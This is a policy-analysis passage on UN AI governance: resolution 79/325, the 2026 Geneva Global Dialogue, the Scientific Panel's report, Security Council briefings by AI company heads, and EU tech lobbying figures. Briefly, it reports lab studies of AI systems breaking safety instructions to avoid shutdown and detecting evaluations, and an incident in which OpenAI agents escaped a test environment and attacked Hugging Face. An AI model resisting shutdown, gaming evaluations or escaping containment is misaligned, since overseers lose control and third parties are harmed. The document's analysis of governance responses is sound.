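The Assembly's decisions are binding within the UN itself. It can create a body, appoint its members, give the Secretary-General tasks and approve the budget. It can also start treaty negotiations. In December 2019 it voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to begin drafting a convention on cybercrime, over the objections of the United States and the EU's members. It adopted the treaty five years later without a vote.

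The states that put their names to a draft resolution and submit it are its sponsors. On a contested subject, the Assembly's president often appoints two ambassadors as co-facilitators, usually one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They circulate a "zero draft", hear objections in informal meetings and revise the text until the objections stop or time runs out. These meetings are normally closed, so outsiders depend on a friendly delegation, as they do at the OECD.

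Few delegations negotiate alone. Political blocs do much of the bargaining over wording, while the UN's five regional groups mostly allocate seats and posts. Developing countries founded the largest bloc, the Group of 77, in 1964. It now has 134 members, more than two-thirds of the Assembly, and usually speaks jointly with China. EU members also negotiate as a bloc. A small mission whose only technology diplomat also covers health and the budget can rely on its bloc's position, but that position contains only what the whole bloc could accept.

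The Assembly adopts a text by consensus if no delegation asks for a vote, so a state can let a text through even if it dislikes it. The Assembly used both consensus and voting on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. It adopted the resolution on AI by consensus. The United States called for a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and lost by 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions. At the OECD, that one objection would have stopped the text.

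### From an advisory body to resolution 79/325

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up an advisory body on AI in October 2023. In September 2024 the body recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. Member states accepted both the same month in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation. According to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), the UN counted 118 countries that took part in none of the influential international processes on AI governance.

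Governments took up the advisory body's two main proposals within days of its final report, but drafts of the Compact had contained versions of both since the spring, months earlier. The body and the diplomats were probably borrowing from each other, much as officials at the OECD and in Brussels did.

Groups outside government had less to show for their work. Civil society organisations took part in early consultations on the Compact, but many saw little evidence that their contributions had affected the talks between states, according to Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*. (Manger works on AI governance at the German foreign ministry and wrote in a personal capacity.)

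Spain and Costa Rica then led the negotiations on resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) of the Panel and the Dialogue. The table compares the resolution with its third revised draft.

| Subject | Third revision | Adopted resolution |
|---|---|---|
| What follows the first two Dialogues | A General Assembly resolution on AI governance, with two co-facilitators to lead the talks | "Common understandings on priority areas", with the second Dialogue's co-chairs leading the talks |
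| Military AI | Outside the scope of the resolution | Outside the scope of the resolution and of everything the Panel and Dialogue do |
| Capacity-building | The Panel and Dialogue "shall contribute", together with UN agencies | The Panel and Dialogue will help to inform and improve it; UN agencies need only consider their work |
| Sessions after 2027 | The Assembly may decide | The same |

The first change matters most. UN diplomats know what a resolution is, how to negotiate one and what happens if somebody calls a vote, but "common understandings" have no such settled procedure. Governments are to agree on them as input to a review of the Compact in the Assembly session starting in September 2027, so they may end up as a page of agreed phrases.

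The two texts do not show who asked for this change. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China at the adoption, said the Group had shown "considerable flexibility", which suggests it gave something up, but he did not say what. A government that opposes UN rules on AI had the most to gain from the softer wording, but that does not prove such a government asked for it.

The resolution provides no new money either, so the UN Secretariat has to support both bodies within its existing resources. States, companies and foundations may make voluntary contributions, which must be public. Mishra and Manger worry that technology companies could use them to gain political influence. Publication makes this easier to spot but does not prevent it.

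### How a dialogue differs from a treaty negotiation

In a treaty negotiation, governments send delegates with instructions to agree on a text. The delegates put disputed words in square brackets, concede some in exchange for others, and eventually adopt a version that states can sign and ratify. They argue over details as small as punctuation because the text may bind their countries for decades.

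Under the resolution, governments and others meet at the Dialogue for up to two days a year to discuss cooperation and share what has worked. Two co-chairs then write a summary, which no state has to approve. This makes it easy for governments to attend and speak frankly, but also to ignore what they heard.

Governments will have to negotiate wording for the first time when they take up the common understandings, in connection with the Dialogue's second session in New York in May 2027. The resolution describes the Dialogue as annual but schedules only the 2026 and 2027 sessions, so the Assembly could let it lapse after 2027.

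### The first session in Geneva

Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia to the UN, chaired the session on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to the United Nations (2026), four bodies shared the secretariat: the Secretary-General's office, the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, UNESCO, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications.

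The resolution lists seven topics, which the co-chairs combined into four themes:

- AI's opportunities and its social, economic and cultural implications
- gaps between countries in skills, computing power and access, along with open-source AI
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, along with the compatibility of national rules
- human rights, along with transparency and human oversight

Safety therefore had half of one theme out of four. The word "frontier" does not appear in the resolution.

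In closing, the co-chairs cited more than 4,200 registered participants from nearly 170 states (the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*). CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants, 163 national delegations and over 60 ministers. The figures probably differ because some of those who registered did not attend. Even 163 delegations is far more than the 44 countries in the OECD's partnership, though about 30 UN members did not attend.

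According to IISD, a sustainable-development research institute, Guterres named four priorities: safety, red lines (outright bans), capacity and transparency. He also renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons, a subject the resolution excludes from the Dialogue.

The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who emphasised adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. For the EU, Roberto Viola of DG Connect asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom (both reported in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Russia's deputy digital minister complained that developers, cloud providers and chipmakers restrict access to frontier technology, and offered to share Russia's experience of building its own models.

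At a press conference on the first day, an AFP reporter asked whether anything concrete would come out of the meeting. López promised a co-chairs' summary and an online "partnership hub" where governments and organisations can list existing projects, according to the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The reporter also asked what frightened the speakers most about AI. Tammsaar and Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's president, both said harm to children.

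The summary appeared by late September. According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence" on four points. The first was that AI holds promise if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks. The second was that countries need investment and cooperation to close the gaps between them. The third was that developers and governments must respect human rights and protect children throughout a system's life. The fourth was that nobody can govern AI alone and that the UN is a good place to meet.

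None of these four is about testing models, reporting incidents or keeping models under control. The co-chairs had mentioned a shared minimum baseline for safety in their closing remarks, but they apparently did not think that governments were converging on it.

### What the consultation found

In the six months before Geneva, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions from governments, companies, universities, campaign groups and individuals. According to IT-Online, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the computing power, skills and institutions they need to use and regulate AI.

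More than 500 submissions included a request for the process to continue beyond July, which IT-Online describes as an area of consensus. That is about a third of the total, and people who want the UN to stay out of AI have little reason to write to it. The Assembly had already scheduled the second session, in 2027, almost a year earlier, so counting it as a success for those submissions would repeat the mistake in the ten-demands example.

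The groups that put safety first did not necessarily have frontier risk in mind. Someone worried about sexual deepfakes and someone worried about an engineered pandemic could both have ticked "safety". CCG, a research centre in Delhi, and GNI, a coalition of companies, academics and rights groups, asked the Dialogue to move "beyond frontier risks like nuclear and biosecurity" and prioritise cybersecurity, human rights and democracy (CCG and GNI, 2026).

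The Global South Alliance's submission, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), called for agreed definitions of red lines. Guterres listed red lines among his priorities, but the co-chairs' four areas of convergence do not include them. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), the Alliance and four other civil society coalitions asked after the session for the summary to list examples of red lines, including AI that meaningfully increases chemical, biological or nuclear threats. Red lines had reached the agenda, but no decision had been made on them, and Guterres had favoured them regardless of these requests.

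CCIA (2026), a US trade association for technology companies, wanted industry to take part "on equal footing with governments". Companies got speaking slots in Geneva, but under the resolution, only governments can negotiate the common understandings. To influence the wording, companies will have to work through national delegations, which the large developers are well able to do.

### Frontier risk when every state has one voice

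A hypothetical country with four officials for all digital policy and no large data centre cannot test a frontier model, and no developer would lose much money if it banned one. Its ambassador can more usefully ask for computing time, training and models that work in the national language. If a hundred ambassadors reason this way, capacity-building will top the agenda even if nobody tried to keep frontier risk off it. An apparent nondecision may therefore only reflect the majority's other priorities.

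The UN is already working on those problems. A UNESCO official told the closing session that 66 UN bodies run a total of 623 AI capacity-building initiatives, only 87 of which involve more than one body.

The two priorities overlap more than the ranking suggests, since a country needs people and computers to test whether a model is safe. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science and technology minister, made this argument in the session on safety. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and the rest of the world 13. She argued that the countries and companies with the most computing power also influence which risks get measured, which tests count and in which languages. She added that models often behave less safely in languages with little digital text, so a safety test in English may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in an Indigenous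 language (the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*).

A government that wants the General Assembly to act on frontier risk would therefore probably do best to propose something that others also want, such as a shared testing centre that any member state can use. The Group of 77 called capacity-building a core priority when it accepted the 2025 resolution, and it has the votes to hold out for it again in 2027. But the centre might spend most of its time testing medical chatbots and school software, which its members need more urgently, rather than the most capable models.

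### The session on safety and the people who led it

Bogantes Zamora led the safety session with Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies founded in 2016. The organisers had invited states and outside groups to apply for such roles, as Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reported.

The first part of the session dealt mainly with making different countries' rules work together. Bogantes Zamora proposed a minimum for governments to reach before the 2027 session, including shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. Japan's representative said his country and its partners in South-East Asia had compared the G7's Hiroshima framework with a regional one and found far more similarities than gaps.

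Syed Ahmed, of the Indian technology company Infosys, was less optimistic. His company had tried to use AI to match rules from different systems and found it hard, because the same word can refer to different duties. For example, he said, "transparency" in one international standard means that a developer can explain a model's output, while in the AI Act it means that the developer can supply evidence such as system logs. He argued that agreeing on vocabulary would not be enough, and that someone would have to match the detailed requirements one by one. A two-day meeting of ambassadors is poorly suited to such slow technical work.

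In September, after heads of AI companies had called for a slower pace, *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay and Bogantes Zamora, 2026) argued that developers should release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. It also called for companies to publish their safety protocols and for incidents to be monitored and reported.

The article lists steps the UN could take immediately. The first is a formal channel to bring the Scientific Panel's evidence into the negotiations before May 2027. The Panel now presents its report at the Dialogue, but nobody has to use it when drafting the common understandings. The second is a common baseline for safety, built from existing texts such as the OECD's AI Principles, the Hiroshima code and the promises companies made in Seoul in 2024. The third is a trust fund to pay for poorer participants to attend, like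 the one that supports the UN's climate science panel.

The first and third steps would take few resources and seem unlikely to draw objections on principle. The baseline is a bigger step than the article suggests when it says these actions have no downside. It would benefit countries outside the OECD and the G7 by giving them a say in standards that others wrote. But the source texts are voluntary, and a company that already meets them could cite a UN baseline as proof that it doesn't need to do more. On release only after independent testing, experts surveyed by the OECD could not agree on thresholds, and the Geneva meeting did not settle the question.

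### The human-rights critique

*Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the legal scholars Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns, examines what delegations said in Geneva. The scholars note that Japan, Türkiye, the Group of 77 and China, and a group of states that promotes AI capacity-building made no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in their statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all referred explicitly to human rights law. The scholars conclude that a rights-based approach divides governments.

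This casts some doubt on the co-chairs' summary, which listed human rights among the areas of convergence. The summary may still be accurate, since the Group of 77 accepted a resolution that names human rights as a topic, and a short speech about computing power might omit them without implying any opposition. But the co-chairs needed nobody's approval for the summary, and they had reasons to describe a meeting they had spent months organising as one where governments drew closer. The 2027 negotiations will be a better test, because a government that objects to a sentence on human rights will then have to say so.

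The scholars also found that the statements contained very little on which forum should keep AI development from endangering peace or security. They thought the Dialogue might produce commitments on only one theme, universal access to AI together with the ability to govern it. This is mixed news for an official worried about loss of control, because wider access to weak models does little harm, but open access to the most capable ones would give more people the chance to misuse them.

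### The argument over universal membership

The strongest argument for including every state is that frontier AI can harm any of them. A cyberattack that uses a frontier model can hit a hospital in any country, including the 118 that other forums leave out. Those countries may also be asked to host data centres or buy systems that they had no part in testing. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, added a practical reason in the safety session. If rules differ widely, developers can move their activities to places with weaker oversight, so they can avoid a rule that only rich countries adopt.

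Baerbock argued that a government need not wait for 192 others to act, which partly undercuts the case for her own institution. She pointed to India, where the authorities objected to a feature of the chatbot Grok that could undress women in photographs, and said that the company soon disabled it. That approach works for a country with a market the size of India's, but a country of two million people can't make a comparable threat and gains more from a common rule.

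The most serious objection to the UN process is that it dilutes texts. The 2025 text became weaker between drafts, and the co-chairs' areas of convergence are so broad that hardly any government could reject them. Universal membership is only part of the reason, since the OECD, with 38 members, also weakens texts. The General Assembly can at least outvote an objector, but its members rarely want to do so on AI, because the text could then lack the support of the United States or China, whose developers it is about.

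The UN process was slow, taking about 21 months to get from the Compact to the first Dialogue. According to Tanner and colleagues, the Scientific Panel estimates that AI agents' capacity for software tasks doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it grew somewhere between eightfold and fortyfold over those 21 months. The AI Act took longer still, but it created binding duties.

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies at centralised control and global governance of AI. Yet the United States had let resolution 79/325 pass a month earlier, and it took part in Geneva at working level. These positions are consistent if it regards the Dialogue as a place to talk, but it would probably resist if the common understandings began to look like rules.

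At a closed discussion in July that Tanner and colleagues summarise, specialists doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much of substance unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues. One thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate work that other institutions already do. Some member states also seem to think that progress depends on the major powers. Romania's delegate used part of his country's few minutes in Geneva to welcome the talks under way between the leading AI powers, and said he hoped they would deepen.

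## The UN Scientific Panel and the Security Council briefings

A scientific assessment body reviews existing research for governments. Its members report what researchers know, where they disagree and what nobody has studied, but do not run their own experiments. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies set up in 1988.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presents its findings at the Global Dialogue and has no formal link to the Security Council. But in September 2026, the Council invited one of the Panel's co-chairs and the heads of three AI companies to speak.

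### The Panel, the IPCC and the International AI Safety Report

| | UN Scientific Panel | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the experts | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | A bureau that governments elect, mostly from names that governments put forward | The chair and his team choose the writers; governments nominate an advisory panel |
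| Whether governments approve the text | No | Yes, the summary line by line | No |
| Whether it may recommend policy | No | No | No |
| How often it reports | Every year, with shorter briefs as needed | A full assessment every five to seven years, with special reports in between | About once a year, with shorter updates |

The biggest difference between the IPCC and the AI Panel is government approval. IPCC delegates go through the summary of each report sentence by sentence, with scientists in the room to object if a change contradicts the evidence. This is slow and gives oil-exporting countries a chance to soften the wording, but a government can't easily reject science that its own delegates approved. Governments could not change the AI Panel's first report, and none has accepted any part of it.

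The IPCC's member states also decide its procedures, including its policy on conflicts of interest. The resolution that created the AI Panel did not specify how the Panel would get such rules. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments could not agree on fuller principles and settled for a vague text.

The International AI Safety Report has a narrower base than the UN's Panel. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN nominated the advisory panel for its interim edition, the *International Scientific Report* (2024). The 75 contributors had full discretion over the content, so they were about as independent as the Panel, but they had no mandate from the General Assembly.

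None of the three may tell governments what to do. At the launch of the Panel's first report, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why it had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Yoshua Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and get in the way of the evidence. His co-chair, Maria Ressa, said this restraint made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila, according to the United Nations transcript.

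In practice, scientific assessment is hard to separate from policy advice. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) writes in its preliminary report that agentic AI "demands action" and calls a UN-based platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists "one promising option". The UN has an interest in that option, and a UN office coordinates the Panel's secretariat. However, the Panel's members control the text and may simply favour the platform themselves.

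### How the UN chose 40 people from 2,600

Anyone could apply until 31 October 2025. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* listed the criteria as expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and genders, with "due consideration" for people whom governments had nominated. More than 2,600 people applied, and the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the applications, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Guterres then recommended 40 people to the Assembly. The members' three-year term began on 12 February 2026 (IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*).

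The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The US delegation argued that the Panel went beyond the UN's mandate, though two Americans sit on it. Six months earlier, the United States had let the resolution that created the Panel pass without a vote. Its position may have hardened since then, or it may have held back its objection until there was a recorded vote.

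The Panel's published list of members gives a country for each. Sorted by the UN's regional groups, with the United States, Israel and Türkiye in the Western group, it looks like this:

| Regional group | Panel members | UN member states |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 29 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 54 |
| Africa | 8 | 54 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 33 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 23 |

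The Western group has 15% of the UN's members and nearly 38% of the Panel's. These figures somewhat overstate the Panel's diversity, because some members work far from the country they are listed under. Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal and Aleksandra Korolova of Latvia, for example, both teach at Princeton. But the United States and China, which have nearly all the frontier developers, have only two members each, or a tenth of the seats together, while EU countries hold a quarter.

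According to the United Nations' *Panel Members* page, the members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments or international organisations, and the technical community. The page does not give the number from each group.

The resolution allows no more than two members of the same nationality or from the same employer, bars UN staff, and requires members to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. Each member has also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine supported the Panel but worried about a conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated. Somebody still has to decide whether a disclosed conflict disqualifies a member, and the Assembly had approved the members before the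 Panel first met.

The resolution came with no new money, so donors matter too. The donors the Panel thanks are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation, and none of them is an AI developer.

### The co-chairs, and Bengio's several roles

The members elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs. The two speak for the Panel in public, and between March and June 2026 they ran a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. Ressa, a journalist, co-founded the Philippine news site Rappler and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. She has worked mostly on disinformation, while Bengio is better known for warning about loss of control over AI, and the preliminary report covers both subjects.

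Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report. This saved time, because he knew the literature and the Panel had only about a month and a half to write. It also makes agreement between the two documents weaker evidence than it looks. The Panel cites the Safety Report in at least seven places, including for the "evidence dilemma", and lists it twice in its references. However, the Panel's 39 other members also agreed, and most of them had no part in the Safety Report.

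Bengio's third role is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit he founded to develop AI that is safe by design. When he addressed the Security Council in September, he called for international agreements to promote technical solutions that make AI safe by design, according to Xinhua. He probably founded LawZero because he already held this view, but LawZero could benefit from such agreements. An IPCC-style conflict-of-interest policy would deal with that kind of overlap openly.

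He also asked the Council for licensing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Under licensing, a company normally needs an authority's permission before it builds or releases something, which would go further than the AI Act's duty to notify the Commission. Less than three months earlier, he had told reporters that the Panel must not make recommendations. He can hold both positions because members serve in a personal capacity. But press reports identified him as the Panel's co-chair, which gives a government that dislikes licensing an excuse to call the Panel political.

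### What the preliminary report found on frontier risk

Ressa described the report as the minimum that all 40 members agreed on, "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The printed disclaimer refers only to a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. The report's figures run to May 2026.

| Subject | What the Panel treats as established | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
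| Capabilities | Progress is fast, and faster still in some areas | Whether productivity gains on individual tasks will add up to gains across the whole economy |
| Cyberattacks | Models find and exploit old flaws in widely used software | Whether defenders will adopt the same tools quickly enough |
| Biological misuse | AI is lowering the expertise an attacker needs | How large the risk is, and under what conditions it could lead to a pandemic |
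| Loss of control | Nobody can guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and some already break them | How several agents behave together, and how to keep control of highly autonomous ones |
| AI that does AI research | Agents beat people at research tasks of up to two hours, but do worse at eight-hour ones | Whether this will speed up progress, as some forecasters expect |

The evidence on capabilities is mostly test scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The Panel explains that such scores can mislead because a model may have seen the answers during training, or may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Still, scores rose on several hard tests, and these problems probably do not explain all of the increase.

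The cyber evidence is more concrete. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used to fix 20 to 30 security bugs a month. In April 2026, using Anthropic's Mythos model, it fixed 423. The Panel also reports the 27-year-old operating-system flaw that the Commission's Expert Forum cited. The Panel's main sources for this evidence are Mozilla and Anthropic. Elsewhere it complains that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share, and it had much the same problem here, although Mozilla had no obvious reason to exaggerate the number of bugs in its own product.

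The Panel's discussion of loss of control relies on laboratory studies in which systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It also cites research showing that models often detect when they are being evaluated. These findings support the claim that control is not guaranteed, but they do not show how likely a serious loss of control is, and the Panel gives neither a probability nor a date. In its main paragraph on loss of control, the Panel claims that the risk "grows significantly" as systems gain agency, but gives no reference. An official trying to persuade a sceptical colleague would do better to quote the studies cited earlier in the report.

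The report came out ten days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so it does not cover the best-known case of such behaviour outside a laboratory. The Panel can publish thematic briefs between its annual reports. The subjects it has named so far include the environment, child safety and financial markets, but not loss of control.

Bengio also told reporters that capabilities might plateau, which would give other countries time to catch up (Inter Press Service's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026)). At the same launch, Guterres told governments "Do not wait" (the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026)), advice that he may give as Secretary-General but the Panel may not. The Panel's first full annual report is due in time for the Global Dialogue's second session in May 2027, according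 to CADE's *The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

The UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, during Britain's presidency, and its second in December 2024, during the United States' presidency, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea convened a third on 24 September 2025, where Bengio spoke (Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025)).

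France, which held the Council's monthly presidency, convened the 2026 meeting (The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*), and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. The agenda item was "Maintenance of international peace and security", according to a photo caption in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). That makes it a formal meeting, unlike the informal "Arria-formula" sessions that members also hold on AI. A formal meeting does not have to produce a decision. Outsiders invited to brief the Council cannot vote or propose a text.

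A European diplomat told Reuters before the briefing that its main aim was to draw attention to the practical risks of AI losing control, and that the key question was whether algorithms interacting with each other could one day trigger a war (The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*). The Panel cannot help with that question, because its mandate excludes military AI. The Security Council, the one UN body that can bind states on security, therefore has no UN scientific panel to advise it on the AI risk closest to its work.

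All three main briefers asked for better reporting of AI incidents. According to Xinhua, Bengio also wanted governments to agree on a common definition of an incident. The OECD had already written one in 2024. Xinhua reported that Altman wanted common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks, and secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could warn each other of new vulnerabilities. He also said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could control them.

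Amodei had the most detailed plan. He first proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. This would add little to international law, because the Biological Weapons Convention has banned developing such weapons by any means since 1975. But the convention has no system for checking compliance. Amodei's second proposal, for ways to evaluate frontier models and verify that states keep their commitments, would therefore be more useful, though much harder to negotiate. Finally, he wanted common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and notification of serious incidents.

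OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, whose Clément Delangue was present when Altman asked for incident reports. Delangue told the Council that Hugging Face had defended itself with a Chinese model because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones, according to The Business Times. This complicates the case for restrictions, because safeguards that stop a model from helping an attacker can also stop it from helping a defender who needs to act quickly. This is one case, and a company that hosts openly shared models has reasons to emphasise it, but anyone who drafts rules on dangerous capabilities will have to deal with this problem.

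### How governments answered

Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, and promised to put AI at the centre of the British G20 presidency in 2027. Barrot called for an international framework. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. Hürriyet Daily News does not quote any of them supporting a particular proposal by the briefers.

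The United States opposed any global regulator. Donald Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. Michael Kratsios, his science and technology adviser, told the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." He said bodies like the Council should share best practices so that countries could build their own expertise. According to the United Nations, Guterres had used almost the same sentence when the Panel published its report in July, but as a reason for governments to act together. Kratsios and Guterres agree that governments need to understand AI but differ over what should follow, so better evidence alone is unlikely to settle their disagreement.

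The United States can veto a Security Council resolution. A presidential statement is weaker but needs the agreement of all 15 members, so the United States can block that too. American opposition therefore ruled out anything resembling a global regulator, though perhaps not a short statement on incidents. Neither Xinhua nor Hürriyet Daily News mentions a draft resolution or presidential statement.

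### Whether the briefing changed what states did

Ministers and ambassadors normally arrive with prepared speeches, so their replies on the day cannot show whether the briefing had any effect, and the evidence has to come from later. Miliband, for example, must have settled his promise about the G20 before Bengio spoke.

The best candidate for an effect of the briefing is an agreement between the United States and China. Amodei asked for incident notification on 23 September. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents with China, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The briefing did not start the idea, because Reuters had already reported that the two governments had discussed a notification system for incidents that reach the level of national security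 (Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). Amodei may even have asked for something he expected to happen anyway, which would still look like a success in any count of demands met.

Altman also had a better opportunity than the Council when he attended a White House dinner with Trump and Xi on 24 September. If he influenced the agreement, he could have done so there or through earlier contacts with US officials, and the public record would look the same.

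The American position on global rules did not change. Kratsios rejected centralised international control of AI at the Council's meeting in September 2025 and again a year later, and Bengio briefed on both occasions. Much had happened in between, including a serious attack by AI agents on a real company, so this is about as clear a test of the briefings' influence as the Council offers. The briefings may still have helped to stop the position from hardening further, but nobody has produced evidence of that.

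European governments took up some of the same ideas that autumn. Finland and Estonia wrote about serious AI incidents in November, but neither sat on the Security Council, and the incidents were reason enough to write. Greece was a member, and its December proposal that the EU itself test safeguards resembles what Amodei and Altman had said about evaluation. But its digital minister more likely got the idea from the Commission's advisers and Hungary's October paper than from a briefing to Greek diplomats in New York.

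The meeting did give the four briefers access to the Council, and it presented loss of control there as a matter of international security. France deserves most of the credit for setting that agenda, since it chose the subject and the guests. Bengio's earlier appearance and the July attack may have influenced that choice, but confirming this would require a statement from a French official or the release of the foreign ministry's preparatory notes.

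## Company lobbying, funded expertise and the charge of capture

Three of the four outsiders who briefed the Security Council in September 2026 run AI companies. Developers know their own models best, so governments had good reason to listen to them, but governments might also have to regulate those companies. Critics often describe such access as capture.

Capture occurs when a special interest's actions cause a lasting shift in public decisions, away from the public interest and towards its own. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected AI risks, uses much the same definition and includes special interests other than the regulated industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a broader definition by Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. By that definition, a charity that won one amendment would have captured the state, so the word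 would be useless as an accusation.

A company that argues for a longer deadline is lobbying, and may well lose. If it tells the AI Office how long a safety test takes, it gives officials information they lacked, which may be correct even though the company benefits from it. A minister who wanted a national AI industry before any company lobbied for one already agreed with the industry. Any of these can be part of capture, but none is enough to establish it.

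*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that capture need not involve corruption. An official who spends five years hearing mostly from developers may sincerely come to see most problems as they do.

### What technology companies spend in Brussels

Most of the spending figures come from Corporate Europe Observatory and its German partner LobbyControl, which add up what lobbyists declare in the EU Transparency Register. Their October 2025 study found that the digital industry's spending had risen by more than half in four years (reported in Kroet 2025, *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*). The total includes 733 companies and associations, according to TechCentral.ie. Registrants declare their budgets in bands, and the study used the lowest value of each band except the smallest, for which it used the midpoint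 (*Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*).

A newer count, LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), covers only organisations that declare at least €1 million, so its total is lower. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counted meetings on AI. *Who really has the EU's ear?* (Kergueno, 2026), written for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, analysed the Commission's published meetings on all subjects.

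| Measure | Figure | Who counted, and what |
|---|---|---|
| Digital industry's lobbying budget | €151 million a year | Both campaign groups, October 2025; all 733 registrants |
| Biggest technology lobbyists' budget | €73 million a year | LobbyControl, 11 May 2026; the 23 that declare at least €1 million |
| Technology lobbyists | 890 full-time equivalents, up from 699 in 2023 | Both groups, October 2025, in The Brussels Times' *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report* |
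| High-level Commission meetings on AI | 84 with industry, 12 with civil society, 1 with researchers | Corporate Europe Observatory, 2023 |
| Commission meetings on all subjects | 16% involved NGOs | Kergueno, December 2024 to April 2026 |

Meta declares more lobbying spending than any other company, over €10 million a year. The biggest technology lobbyists together declare more than the biggest in finance (€66.75 million) or energy (€52 million).

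Technology companies declared 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of the European Parliament in the first half of 2025, or about three per working day, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. The two groups told the press that AI was the most common subject (MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025)). But none of the budget figures shows how much was spent on AI, let alone frontier AI. Meta's €10 million, for example, also pays for lobbying on data protection and advertising.

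The register both overstates and understates lobbying spending. After the two groups complained about suspicious entries in 2025, its staff changed declarations worth €47.7 million. Only about €2.5 million of this was spending that companies had failed to declare, and the rest was reductions and deleted entries. The groups still suspect a lot of under-reporting and give some convincing examples, such as a biogas association with 12 full-time lobbyists and a declared budget below €100,000. They also dropped 16 implausibly high entries from their 2026 total, none from an organisation with a Brussels office.

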